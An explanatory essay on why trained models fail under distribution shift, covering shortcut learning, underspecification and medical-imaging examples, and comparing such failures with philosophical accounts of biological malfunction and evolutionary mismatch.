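# When a trained model fails outside its training distribution: malfunction or mismatch with its environment

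## What is an out-of-distribution failure, and what would make it a malfunction?

An out-of-distribution failure occurs when a machine-learning model performs poorly or behaves harmfully because the cases it receives in use differ from the cases it learned from. Machine learning builds software from examples instead of hand-written rules. To make a program that recognises skin cancer, engineers collect photographs of skin labelled with the correct diagnosis, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its answers largely match the diagnoses. The trained model usually does well on new photographs of the same sort, but it may do much worse on photographs from another clinic with different cameras and patients.

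A model's accuracy can drop sharply outside its training distribution. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports that the best algorithm in a 2019 skin-imaging challenge had a balanced accuracy (its average accuracy across the diagnoses) of 82.0% on images of a familiar kind, but 58.8% on a set that better reflected the variety of real clinics. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 radiology algorithms, 81% of which were also less accurate on data from outside the source they were developed on.

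A model can fail outside its training distribution without having changed. Its internal settings are the same, and it would still give the same answers to the same pictures, which makes the failure hard to classify. A thing malfunctions when something wrong with it prevents it from performing its function, meaning what it is supposed to do. A mismatch occurs when an intact system fails because its environment differs from the one it fits. An out-of-distribution failure looks like a mismatch, but a model that learned the wrong pattern from the examples someone chose for its training is arguably not intact.

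### Training and the held-out test

X is the input to a model, such as a photograph, and Y is the correct answer. The training examples come from a probability distribution over such pairs, P(X,Y), called the training distribution. Nobody observes P directly, and engineers have only a finite sample from it.

A model is a function f with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training runs f on some examples, measures the error, adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average error, and repeats. In the standard picture, which *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) sets out, training selects one function from all those the parameters could produce, based on its score on the training data.

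A low error on the training examples proves little, because a model could simply memorise them. So engineers keep some examples back and test the finished model on those. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, spell out what this "holdout method" measures. With n held-out examples and an error measure ℓ (for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one), there are two quantities to keep apart:

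- the test score, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), which is the average error on the examples at hand;
- the expected error, E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average error over the whole distribution.

The score is a fair estimate of the expected error as long as the held-out examples played no part in building the model, they were drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and there are enough of them. If a model gets 50 of 1,000 such examples wrong, its expected error is probably between about 3.6% and 6.4%.

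That guarantee is strong, but it applies only to P. Suppose two settings of the parameters give functions that agree on nearly everything P is likely to produce and disagree elsewhere. They tie on both the training data and the held-out data, since both come from P, so neither dataset gives a reason to prefer the better one. If the model is then used on a different distribution, its behaviour there depends on which of the two functions training happened to produce, and the test score doesn't indicate which one that is.

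*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists out-of-distribution failure among five practical research problems about accidents. It describes a model that learns from one distribution, p₀, and then works on another, p*. The goal is for the model to perform well on p* often, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. The running example is a cleaning robot that has learned to clean factory floors with harsh chemicals and then uses them in an office. Good performance usually depends on the two distributions being identical, described there as an "extremely brittle implicit contract". The paper also notes that a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones and is often highly confident in its mistakes.

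### How the distribution can change

Distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the distribution the model is used on. Shifts are usually classified by which factor of the joint distribution P(X,Y) changes. The joint distribution can be factored as P(X) times P(Y given X), or as P(Y) times P(X given Y). The medical examples here come from *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026).

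| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y given X) | A model that learned from younger patients now receives older ones. |
| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X given Y) | A disease is commoner at the second hospital, but its symptoms are identical. |
| Concept shift | P(Y given X) | Nothing need stay the same | Doctors redefine sepsis, so the same measurements call for a different diagnosis. |

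Covariate shift can raise a model's overall error even though the right answer for any given patient has not changed, because a model approximates the right answers best where it had the most training examples. Suppose it errs on 2% of younger patients and 30% of older ones. In a hospital where 95% of patients are younger, its overall error is 3.4%. In one where 80% are older, the error is 24.4%. The difference comes entirely from the mix of patients, since the model would give any one patient the same answer in either hospital.

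Label shift changes base rates. Suppose a model flags 90% of people who have a disease and 10% of people who do not. Where half the patients are ill, a flagged patient has a 90% probability of being ill. Where one in ten is ill, that probability falls to 50%, because there are now enough healthy patients to produce as many false alarms as correct flags. A model that still reports 90% is badly overconfident, even though the disease looks exactly as it did before. The fix in this case is fairly simple, and *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) recommends adjusting the model for the new frequencies.

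The same work ranks concept shift as the most severe kind, because the link between evidence and answer has changed. Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, discuss a classifier that has learned to recognise COVID-19 by cough, fever and loss of smell. The virus mutates, and some years later those symptoms are less typical of it. The rule was good when the classifier learned it. Users who don't know which symptoms the model relies on may not anticipate the problem.

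Real shifts are rarely this pure. Butler and colleagues say that in healthcare several factors usually change together, so a remedy for one kind of shift may do little. Nor can any model withstand every shift. If P(Y given X) may change without limit, then for any model there is a possible world in which all its answers are wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats theory in this area as a way to state and test assumptions about the shift, rather than as a search for an algorithm that works under every shift. A model's failure under some shift does not by itself show that the model is defective.

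### Wrong, broken or out of place

People who report that a model "failed" may have any of three complaints in mind.

When people say a model failed, they may mean only that it gave a wrong output. Engineers call this an error. Electropedia's *error* (2024), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines it as a discrepancy between a computed or measured value and the correct one. A wrong output does not necessarily indicate a deeper problem. A model with an expected error rate of 5% will give some wrong answers even on its training distribution while performing as well as its test score indicated.

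People who call such a failure a malfunction may mean that the system is broken. Electropedia (2015) defines a *fault* as an "inability to perform as required, due to an internal state". A corrupted parameter file would qualify, and so would a bug that feeds the model its images upside down. An earlier version of the definition, reproduced in the OPC Foundation's reference material for industrial software, explicitly excluded inability caused by a lack of external resources.

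Or they may mean that somebody is using the system where it does not fit. Standard engineering terms describe this complaint less well. IISE's *Quality Assurance & Reliability*, a glossary from a society of industrial engineers, defines a "misuse failure" as one in which the stresses of use exceed the item's stated capabilities. But a photograph of an elderly patient puts no stress on a model, and the hospital may never have received a statement of the model's capabilities. Electropedia's *failure* (2015) is no easier to apply, because it defines failure as a loss of ability, and a model that never learned to diagnose the elderly has not lost that ability.

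Two thermometers can both give the wrong temperature for a room when only one of them is broken. Suppose the room is at 19°C. One thermometer shows 12°C because its tube is cracked and some of the liquid has leaked out. The other is intact but shows 31°C because somebody is holding it next to a hot radiator. Its liquid has expanded just as it should for the air around the bulb. If both are moved to the far wall, the intact thermometer will read correctly, while the cracked one will still read low. Mysa's *Room Temperature Seems Wrong*, a thermostat maker's help page, makes the same distinction when it attributes most odd readings to factors such as where the device hangs "rather than a defect".

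Some out-of-distribution failures are harder to classify than the thermometer by the radiator. Suppose a thermometer's glass is sound, but its maker checked the scale only at around 20°C. It reads correctly in a warm room and becomes less accurate as the air gets colder. Carrying it into a cold shed does not seem to be all that went wrong. The note to Electropedia's entry on faults allows for deficiencies of specification, design and manufacture, so the thermometer could count as faulty if somebody requires it to work in sheds. If the maker sold it only for living rooms, it looks like a sound instrument in the wrong place. Whether it is faulty depends partly on what it is supposed to do, and theories of biological function disagree about what a thing is supposed to do. It also depends on the thermometer's operating conditions, the stated range of circumstances in which it is meant to work.

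A trained model often resembles this last thermometer. It may have learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no stable connection with the task. Perhaps that is why writers use the language of both malfunction and mismatch. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* has "breaking" in its title, but its introduction describes the same risk as a "potential mismatch" between two groups of people. Ratti and Zuchowski also write of a mismatch, between the deployment and training distributions. Amodei and colleagues, by contrast, group the problem with bad decisions caused by poor or insufficient training data or an insufficiently expressive model, which places the problem in how people built the system.

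### What depends on the label

Calling a failure a malfunction rather than a mismatch can change how people try to fix it. Butler and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It works well at the hospital that developed it and badly at another. Investigators see that the inputs are distributed differently and try importance weighting, a standard correction for covariate shift that gives more weight to training examples resembling the new patients. It barely helps. Then they notice that the hospitals use different monitoring equipment, so the same patient would produce different readings at each. The right remedy was to calibrate the measurements, but someone who assumed the model was broken would have kept adjusting the model instead.

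Who is to blame also depends on whether the failure is a malfunction. Epic Systems sells a sepsis model that more than half of American hospitals use. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model performs worse in hospitals with more sepsis cases, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. If that is a defect, Epic is to blame. If the model is sound but unsuited to such hospitals, some of the blame belongs to whoever installed it without testing it locally, and some perhaps still to Epic, if it did not make the model's limits clear.

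Official records are a poor guide to whether a failure is a malfunction or a mismatch. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined 943 adverse event reports that the US Food and Drug Administration received about devices with machine-learning functions. The people who filed the reports classified 91% of them as "malfunction", against 77% for other medical devices. The figure can't be generalized to all machine-learning devices, because fewer than five products account for more than 98% of the reports. Even for those products the label is unreliable, since many of the "malfunctions" of one blood-glucose monitor were user errors, such as using an expired cartridge of test strips. The system also has no means of reporting a covariate shift or a change in the relation between patients' characteristics and their outcomes,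 since neither is an adverse event, so its records will tend to show malfunctions rather than mismatches.

The label also determines what a test has to show. Someone can detect a cracked thermometer by checking it in any room of known temperature, but can find out whether a thermometer suits a particular spot only by trying it there. For a model, that means collecting many cases from the place of use. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that puts a patient's chance of a disease at 80%. One healthy patient doesn't show that the device is wrong, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if the device gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 are ill, something is clearly wrong.

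Even a large local sample can mislead testers who look only at the average. MIT's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst for up to 75% of the patients at a second, even though their average scores there were still high.

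## Why does a model that learned its training data well fail when the environment changes?

Training selects a rule by its score on the training data, and the rule that scores best on one hospital's data may depend on something that holds only at that hospital. Several rules may also tie for the best score, and chance then determines which one the model learns. The first problem is called shortcut learning and the second underspecification, names that two works from 2020 made familiar. The problems overlap, but they have different implications for whether a model is defective. A shortcut can be the best rule anyone could extract from the training data, whereas an underspecified model fails even though the same data and code could just as well have produced one that keeps working.

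### Shortcut learning

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures that kept this pattern. Its accuracy fell to the level of guessing on pictures that broke the pattern, because it had learned to go by position instead of shape.

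Many rules are possible for such a task, and they differ in how far their success extends:

| Rule | Works on the training pictures | Works on held-out pictures | Works when positions change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "star" if any pixel is white | No | No | No |
| Memorise each training picture | Yes | No | No |
| Go by position | Yes | Yes | No |
| Go by shape | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A held-out test can detect a model that memorised its training examples, but it cannot distinguish a model that uses position from one that uses shape, because both rules give the same answers throughout the training distribution. The training pictures also did not show that the network's makers wanted it to use shape. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended rule is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", although people usually have firm expectations about it.

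Geirhos and colleagues trace a network's preference for a feature such as position to its architecture, its training data, the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and the procedure that adjusts its parameters. This network connected every pixel to every unit of its first layer, which made position easy to use. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over a picture, could not have taken this shortcut. Standard training procedures also favour simple functions, and the most common loss function does little to make a network learn more once one simple feature predicts the answers.

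Photographs of cows usually show grass too, so a model can learn to detect grass and then miss a cow on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token on the scan. The hospital's identity and its pneumonia rate were enough for fairly good predictions.

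Some shortcuts result from the disease itself. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that shows up on later X-rays. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a collapsed-lung detector that scored 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without them. The score is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A diagnosis would be most useful for the patients without drains, since nobody has treated them yet.

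### A hospital where the shortcut is the best rule

Learning a shortcut does not require any mistake in training, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a model has to decide from an X-ray whether a patient has a certain disease, and half of the patients have it. The image offers two clues:

- a genuine sign of the disease, which agrees with the correct diagnosis 80% of the time in any hospital;
- a marker left by the scanner, which agrees with the diagnosis 95% of the time in the training hospital and 50% of the time in a new one.

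Perhaps the training hospital sends its sickest patients to a particular machine, and the new hospital does not. The rates are the same for ill and healthy patients. The two clues are also independent given the diagnosis, so among patients with the same diagnosis, the marker is no more likely to be right when the sign is right.

The best prediction follows from the odds of disease, which are the probability that the patient is ill divided by the probability that the patient is healthy. The odds start at 1, because half of the patients are ill. A clue that is right 80% of the time multiplies or divides them by 0.8/0.2 = 4, depending on which way it points. A clue that is right 95% of the time multiplies or divides them by 0.95/0.05 = 19. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

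log-odds of disease = s × ln 4 + m × ln 19 ≈ 1.39s + 2.94m

Here s is +1 if the genuine sign points to disease and −1 if it points to health, and m is the same for the marker. The best predictor answers "ill" when the total is above zero. Because 2.94 is larger than 1.39, the total is above zero exactly when m is +1, so the marker alone determines the answer. The genuine sign changes only the predictor's confidence, which is 98.7% when the two clues agree and 82.6% when they disagree.

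For every 1,000 patients, the clues work out as follows:

| | Training hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Both clues right | 760 | 400 |
| Only the marker right | 190 | 100 |
| Only the sign right | 40 | 400 |
| Both clues wrong | 10 | 100 |
| **Correct answers from following the marker** | **950** | **500** |
| **Correct answers from following the sign** | **800** | **800** |

The accuracy of the best possible predictor for the training hospital therefore falls from 95% to 50%, while a predictor that uses only the sign stays at 80%. The first predictor also becomes badly overconfident. When the clues disagree in the new hospital, it still gives the marker's answer a probability of 82.6%, but that answer is now right in only 100 of 500 such cases. This is a concept shift, because the probability of disease given the same image has changed.

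In this example, the model fails because it learned its training data optimally. No rule based on these two clues can beat 95% accuracy in the training hospital, and a model that used only the sign would have scored 15 points lower there. Engineers who compared the two models on held-out images would have picked the one that later fails. More images from the same hospital would only make the estimate of the marker's 95% accuracy more precise.

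A radiologist knows that scanner markers have nothing to do with disease, but that knowledge comes from outside the training data, so a model can rely on the markers and still have learned those data well. The people who set up the training could build that knowledge into the model, for example by masking the markers, and it may be negligent not to. Any negligence would be theirs, since the training found the best rule for the data they supplied.

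Real models show a similar pattern. In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025) used each patient's clinical context to estimate how probable a disease was before the X-ray. When they matched and reweighted the patients so that this prior probability was no longer correlated with the diagnosis, the models did worse. Some of the models' apparent skill at reading X-rays had depended on which patients doctors suspected of being ill.

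*Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies models that answer questions about videos and can learn regularities between the wording of a question and its answer. A model that combines such a regularity with what the video shows "does what the objective asks", but the paper still counts the regularity as a problem when it holds only in the training distribution and displaces the visual evidence. The scanner marker meets both conditions, since it decides the answer whenever the two clues conflict.

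### Underspecification

The failure in the hospital example has a different cause if we change one number. Suppose the marker agrees with the diagnosis 80% of the time in the training hospital, as often as the sign does. When the two clues disagree, each is equally likely to be right. A model that follows the marker and a model that follows the sign both score 80%, and no other rule does better. The training data therefore doesn't favour either model, but in the new hospital the one that follows the marker falls to 50% while the one that follows the sign stays at 80%.

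In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models with equally strong held-out performance. The pipeline includes the data, the model's design and the training code. To find out whether such models differ, they trained the same model repeatedly and changed only the random seed, an arbitrary number that fixes the model's initial parameters and the order of the training examples. They then ran stress tests, which measure performance on inputs that differ from the training data in some chosen way.

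In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The copies performed almost identically on the ordinary test, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. Their accuracy varied more on ImageNet-C, which adds corruptions such as blur and pixelation to the test photographs. For pixelated photographs, the standard deviation was about 2.4 points, some twenty times as large.

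D'Amour and colleagues also found that models that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina had similar test scores but performed differently on images from a type of camera absent from their training data. In the same study, versions of BERT, a language model, differed in how much they relied on stereotyped associations between gender and occupation.

One set of models for predicting acute kidney injury from hospital records could use the time of day, which partly reflects how a hospital schedules its work. Removing the timestamps did not lower the ordinary test score, so a model could be equally accurate on that test without them.

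D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, in which the best predictor for the training distribution has to use the shortcut. The 95% marker is a structural case, because a model that ignores it scores 15 points lower in the training hospital. Better training cannot prevent this failure, since it makes the model more likely to rely on the marker. Critics have a stronger case for calling the pipeline flawed when the problem is underspecification, because a sturdier model with the same test score was available. But it is harder to call the particular model faulty, because it was as good as all the others by the only standard its makers applied.

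### Larger models and broader data

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues wrote that adding more data rarely removes shortcuts. Models and datasets have since grown much larger, but studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that size alone still doesn't reliably remove them, while data that vary in the right respects do help.

A larger model can represent more complicated rules, but if the hospital marker is the best guide in the training distribution, a larger model should learn to rely on it too. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 models that match images with text. They measured accuracy on the group of images where each model did worst, which is usually a group where a shortcut misleads it. The number of parameters correlated well with accuracy on ImageNet (0.68, where 1 means the rankings match perfectly).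 The correlation fell to 0.48 on a test with one shortcut, in which gender is associated with hair colour, and to 0.05 on a test with two shortcuts, in which both the background and a nearby object suggest the wrong type of car.

When models differed only in size, the larger ones did 4.2 points worse on average on the car test. But the results varied widely, and the larger model did better in 12 comparisons and the smaller in 13, so size probably made no dependable difference. The models had at most 3.6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

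Other studies of model size have found different effects. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tested models on pictures that conflict with what language alone would suggest, for instance about an object's colour. Larger models followed the picture more often, with the rate rising from 58% to 87% in one model family and from 75% to 96% in another. But *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation* (2026), which used software diagrams that contradict common expectations, found that size helped one family and hurt another.

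*VagueBench* (2026) reports that larger models' success rates fell more when testers removed some of the context that usually accompanies a task for an embodied agent, such as a robot. The success rate of a model with 72 billion parameters fell from 43.5% to 28.4%, a relative drop of 34.7%, compared with 4.2% for a model with 3 billion. But the smallest model's success rate had little room to fall, since it started at just 1.9%. The largest model still did best after the change.

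Language models can learn accidental patterns from the fine-tuning examples that teach them how to respond. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examined three sizes of the Tülu 3 model, from 8 to 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same examples. The smallest model followed such patterns most consistently, but even the largest had clearly learned them. For example, the phrase "Write a Python function" made all three leave out the sentence that usually introduces the code.

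Increasing model size may help more with underspecification. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predictions of language models that differed only in their seeds. The predictions diverged during training, then converged again in the larger models but not in the smaller ones. If this holds generally, chance has less influence on what a large model learns. However, models that agree could still all have learned the same shortcut.

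Broader training data are a more promising remedy, provided they include hospitals where the marker is uninformative. Suppose half of the training images come from the original hospital, where the marker is right 95% of the time, and half from hospitals where it is right 50% of the time. Over the whole collection the marker is right 72.5% of the time, so its weight falls to ln(0.725/0.275) ≈ 0.97, below the sign's 1.39. The best predictor now follows the sign and keeps its 80% accuracy in the new hospital. This switch happens once more than a third of the images come from hospitals where the marker is uninformative, so adding more images from the original hospital would not produce it.

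This remedy can fail if the model can tell which hospital an image comes from, because the best rule is then to follow the marker in the original hospital and the sign elsewhere. In an unfamiliar hospital, the model's behaviour depends on which known hospital the images resemble. Pathology models, which analyse microscope images of tissue, do pick up information about where an image comes from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that the internal representations of ten such models reflected the medical centre more strongly than the type of cancer.

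In *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity*, Zhang, Li and Zhang (2026) tested whether models match images by tissue type or by institution. They gave each model a reference image and two candidates, one showing the same kind of tissue from another institution and the other showing a different kind from the same institution. The model had to pick the better match, and guessing would give 50%. On lung-cancer images from three institutions, five specialised pathology models scored between 18% and 44%. Scores so far below chance mean the models were systematically matching images by institution. Models trained on over 100 million images did about as well as models trained on far fewer.

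General-purpose models that handle both text and images scored 47% to 59% on the same task without special training in pathology. The comparison was not quite equal, because these models received instructions to ignore staining differences, which the specialised models could not receive. On another dataset, though, one general-purpose model narrowly beat the best specialised one even without those instructions. Zhang and colleagues suspect the cause is what pathology models learn to do rather than how much data they have.

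Training data that varies in the feature that will change seems to work best. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) trained models with an added objective that makes their results less dependent on the scanner. With images from only three types of scanner, generalisation across six test scanners improved by 27%, and the gains levelled off at five types. Two similar scanners from the same manufacturer added little.

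Sarridis and colleagues also found that training data mattered more consistently than model size. Models trained on a carefully filtered collection of about 2 billion images averaged 78.7% on the car test, while models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size averaged 54.1%. They credit the filtering for the difference, although the two groups of models also differed in design.

A model can also gain breadth from earlier training. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) describes a network trained to tell dogs from cats in photographs where the animals' colour was a misleading clue. The network relied on colour when trained from scratch, but relied more on the animal itself if it had first been trained on ImageNet, which contains dogs and cats.

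A model can perform worse overall when it stops using a shortcut. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models on 124 misleading patterns from real images and found that even the best models of the time often relied on them. Extra training on artificial examples helped with patterns the models had not seen before, but it lowered their overall performance. We would expect this trade-off from the hospital example, since a model that stops using the marker loses 15 points wherever the marker still works.

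### When the training itself is at fault

Some models fail because their training went wrong. The data was enough to identify a rule that works in the new environment, but training missed it. One common cause is underfitting, in which a model has too few parameters or trains too briefly to learn the pattern in its data. For the mixed collection of hospital images, for example, the best rule is to follow the sign. If training stops before the model learns to detect the sign, the model might score 60% when 80% was possible. Such a model does badly even on its training distribution, like the rule that calls every picture with a white pixel a star.

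Training can also go wrong in the middle of a run. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released 45 language-model training runs, with nine new seeds for each of five model sizes. According to *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025), two of the runs at the largest size had sudden spikes in training error and ended as outliers in performance. The other runs used the same data and design without this trouble, so the data is unlikely to be the cause.

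A bug can be harder to spot. Suppose engineers assemble the mixed collection, but an error in the loading code skips every image from the additional hospitals. The model trains only on images from the original hospital, learns to follow the marker and scores 50% in the new hospital. Its parameters could be identical to those of the model in the original example. But that model had learned the best rule its makers' data supported, while this one learned the wrong rule because the loading error excluded the images that would have corrected it.

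An ordinary held-out test may reveal the bug, since the model would score 72.5% on held-out images from the whole mixed collection when 80% was possible. But engineers rarely know the best possible score, and they might attribute 72.5% to the difficulty of the task. If the same faulty code also loads the held-out images, the model will score 95% and the bug will go unnoticed. Comparing the finished model with its twin from the original example wouldn't reveal the bug either, because the two are identical. If only one of them is defective, the defect must lie in something other than its parameters, such as its history or what it is supposed to do.

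## How do theories of biological function tell a broken part from a working part in the wrong environment?

Philosophers of biology also appeal to history and purpose to decide whether something is defective. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. A heart that cannot pump is malfunctioning, but one that pumped silently would not be, so an account of malfunction has to explain why pumping is the heart's function and thumping is not. The selected-effects account appeals to the history of hearts, the causal-role account to what the heart contributes to a system that someone wants to understand, and the biostatistical account to what is typical of the species.

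### Selected effects

On the selected-effects account, which Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed in the 1980s and 1990s, a trait's function is whatever earlier instances of it did that led natural selection to favour it. Griffiths and Matthewson (2018), in *Evolution, dysfunction and disease*, quote Neander's formula that functions are "effects for which traits were selected by natural selection". Pumping blood is the heart's function because it helped ancestral animals survive and reproduce, which caused hearts to spread. Hearts also thumped, but that made no difference to their spread. Holding up spectacles is useful, but it is not a function of noses, because noses did not spread for that reason.

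Millikan called these functions proper functions, where "proper" has its older sense of "one's own". A proper function sets a standard that an organ can fail to meet. A heart deformed from birth may never have pumped well, but pumping is still its function because it belongs to a lineage of hearts that spread because they pumped blood. The standard does not depend on average performance, since fertilising eggs is the function of sperm even though nearly all of them fail to do it.

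Most defenders of the account now base a trait's function on recent selection, which explains why the trait has persisted rather than why it first appeared. Justin Garson extends the account to selection within a lifetime, as when some neural connections outlast others because of what they do. Whether training a model is selection in this sense is a further question.

An organ can perform its function only in suitable surroundings, which Millikan called Normal conditions. These are the conditions that help explain how earlier instances of the trait did what selection favoured them for. Normal conditions can be rare. For sperm they include an egg nearby, though most sperm never meet one. On Millikan's view, an organ that cannot perform its function is malfunctioning only if its own makeup is the reason. If a background condition is missing, the organ may be sound.

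*A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* (Cofnas, 2016) defines a mismatch as a change in the environment that makes a trait unable, or less able, to produce its selected effects. Such a mismatch may do no harm. For example, mice may have mechanisms whose function is to escape from cats. Where there are no cats, these mechanisms never perform that function, but the mice are better off.

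Elselijn Kingma, a philosopher of medicine, objects that we can rarely confirm the evolutionary history of a trait. Griffiths and Matthewson reply that for many traits that matter to medicine, it is obvious how failure would reduce an animal's chances of surviving and reproducing, and obvious that this effect has helped to maintain the trait. Reading is a harder case because it is probably too recent for selection to have favoured it. If so, the account implies that an inability to learn to read is not itself a malfunction. Jerome Wakefield, who uses the account to define mental disorder, answers that we regard this inability as a disorder because we presume that the failure of some older mental ability causes it.

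### Causal roles and statistical norms

Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 that a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of a larger system that a researcher wants to explain. For a physiologist explaining circulation, the heart's function is to pump blood. The capacity need not be related to survival. Griffiths and Matthewson mention, for example, that Jared Diamond analyzed plants and animals by what they contributed to colonial expansion.

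Cummins denied that functions explain why organs exist. In a passage quoted in *Functional Analysis and Etiology*, he argued that what the heart does is "causally irrelevant to its presence". A heart's pumping today did not cause that heart to form, but selected-effects theorists can answer that the pumping of earlier hearts helped cause later ones to form.

Cummins's account suits research into how bodies work, because an anatomist can discover how a fish's jaw crushes snails without knowing how the jaw evolved. It is less useful for identifying malfunctions. A heart that has stopped contributes nothing to circulation, so by Cummins's definition it no longer has that function. To call this a malfunction, a researcher needs a further standard, such as what other hearts do. The same problem arises with abnormal environments. Collapsed lungs contribute nothing to breathing, and neither do healthy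 lungs in an airless room. A researcher can trace the two failures to different causes, but his definition gives no basis for calling only one of them a malfunction. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, argues that even explanations of how bodies operate rely on a notion of normal function that is missing from Cummins's original definition.

Christopher Boorse, a philosopher of medicine, defines malfunction statistically. His biostatistical account compares a part with the same part in a reference class, which is an age group of one sex of a species. A part's normal function is what such parts typically contribute to survival and reproduction in that class. An internal state is a disease if it reduces a part's ability below typical efficiency. On this account, if a young woman's kidneys filter far less blood than those of most women her age, they are malfunctioning,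 regardless of how kidneys evolved.

Boorse's treatment of the environment has changed. His 1977 definition of disease also covered limits on a part's ability "caused by environmental agents". *Biological normativity* (Veit 2021) sets out the updated version, in which a part is healthy if it is ready to perform its normal functions "on typical occasions". Undamaged lungs in an airless room pass this test, because they would work normally on a typical occasion.

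### Why a clot does not break the heart

When a clot blocks an artery, blood may stop circulating while the heart goes on pumping. The heart is not broken, but it is hard to say why. The pumping of ancestral hearts circulated blood, which carried oxygen to the tissues and so kept animals alive. All of these effects helped hearts spread. If circulating blood is one of the heart's functions, a heart behind a clot is failing to perform it.

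Neander proposed in 1995 that a part malfunctions only when it cannot perform its most specific function, the one it can carry out "more or less on its own". Garson later developed this rule, and philosophers now call this function the part's proximal function. The heart pumps by itself, but circulating blood also requires vessels and enough blood. According to Fagerberg's *A Domino Theory of Disease* (2024), the proximal function is the most specific effect in an analysis that still treats the part as a single unit. The heart's ventricles have more specific effects, but an analysis that separates them no longer treats the heart as one part.

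Neander thought that all the effects in a part's causal chain were functions, but that the part malfunctioned only when it failed to produce the proximal one. Fagerberg and Garson, in *Proper Functions are Proximal Functions*, argue that only the proximal effect is a function. Circulating blood is then the function of the circulatory system. They argue that if more distant effects counted, the heart, the liver and the lungs would all have the same function, since all of them keep the animal alive.

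They also argue that people need to know proximal functions to make repairs. When a car's engine stops, every part of it is failing to help move the car, but it would be foolish to replace them all. In Neander's example, an animal cannot conceive because her Fallopian tubes are blocked, but biologists do not conclude that her ovaries are malfunctioning. An animal that never meets a mate is an even clearer case. If reproduction were a function of each of its organs, they would all be malfunctioning.

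Biologists often call more distant effects functions, though. When they ask what a zebra's stripes are for, they want an answer such as "deterring biting flies", not "reflecting light in a certain pattern". Garson dismisses this usage as loose talk.

The dispute matters less for malfunction than it might seem, because applying Millikan's Normal conditions to the clot leads to the same conclusion. The heart would circulate blood if the artery were clear, so its own makeup doesn't explain the failure, whichever effect we call its function. The proximal rule mainly makes malfunction easier to judge, since a doctor can check whether the heart is pumping without working out what it would do in a normal body.

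### Fuel failure and signal failure

Fagerberg uses proximal functions to distinguish two kinds of mismatch, fuel failure and signal failure. In a fuel failure, a part cannot perform its proximal function because the environment lacks something the part needs that was present where it evolved. Her example is lungs without breathable air. "Fuel" here means any condition the part needs, not just a source of energy.

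Signal failure affects parts whose proximal function is to respond to something. The part responds to its input as it should, but the input differs from what it was in the environment where the part evolved, so the response no longer has its usual wider effects. For example, a newly hatched gosling has an imprinting mechanism that attaches it to the first large moving object it sees, normally its mother. If it sees a fox first, it becomes attached to the fox. The mechanism has performed its proximal function, but the attachment brings none of the usual benefits.

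Some failures in strange environments are not mismatches of the part in question. If a farmer takes away a gosling's mother after the gosling has imprinted on her, the gosling loses the benefits of the attachment, but the imprinting mechanism has contributed everything it normally does.

| Case | Does the part perform its proximal function? | Where the problem lies |
|---|---|---|
| A heart that cannot beat | No | In the heart |
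| A heart behind a clot | Yes | In the artery |
| Healthy lungs in an airless room | No | In the environment |
| An imprinting mechanism when a fox appears first | Yes | In the environment |

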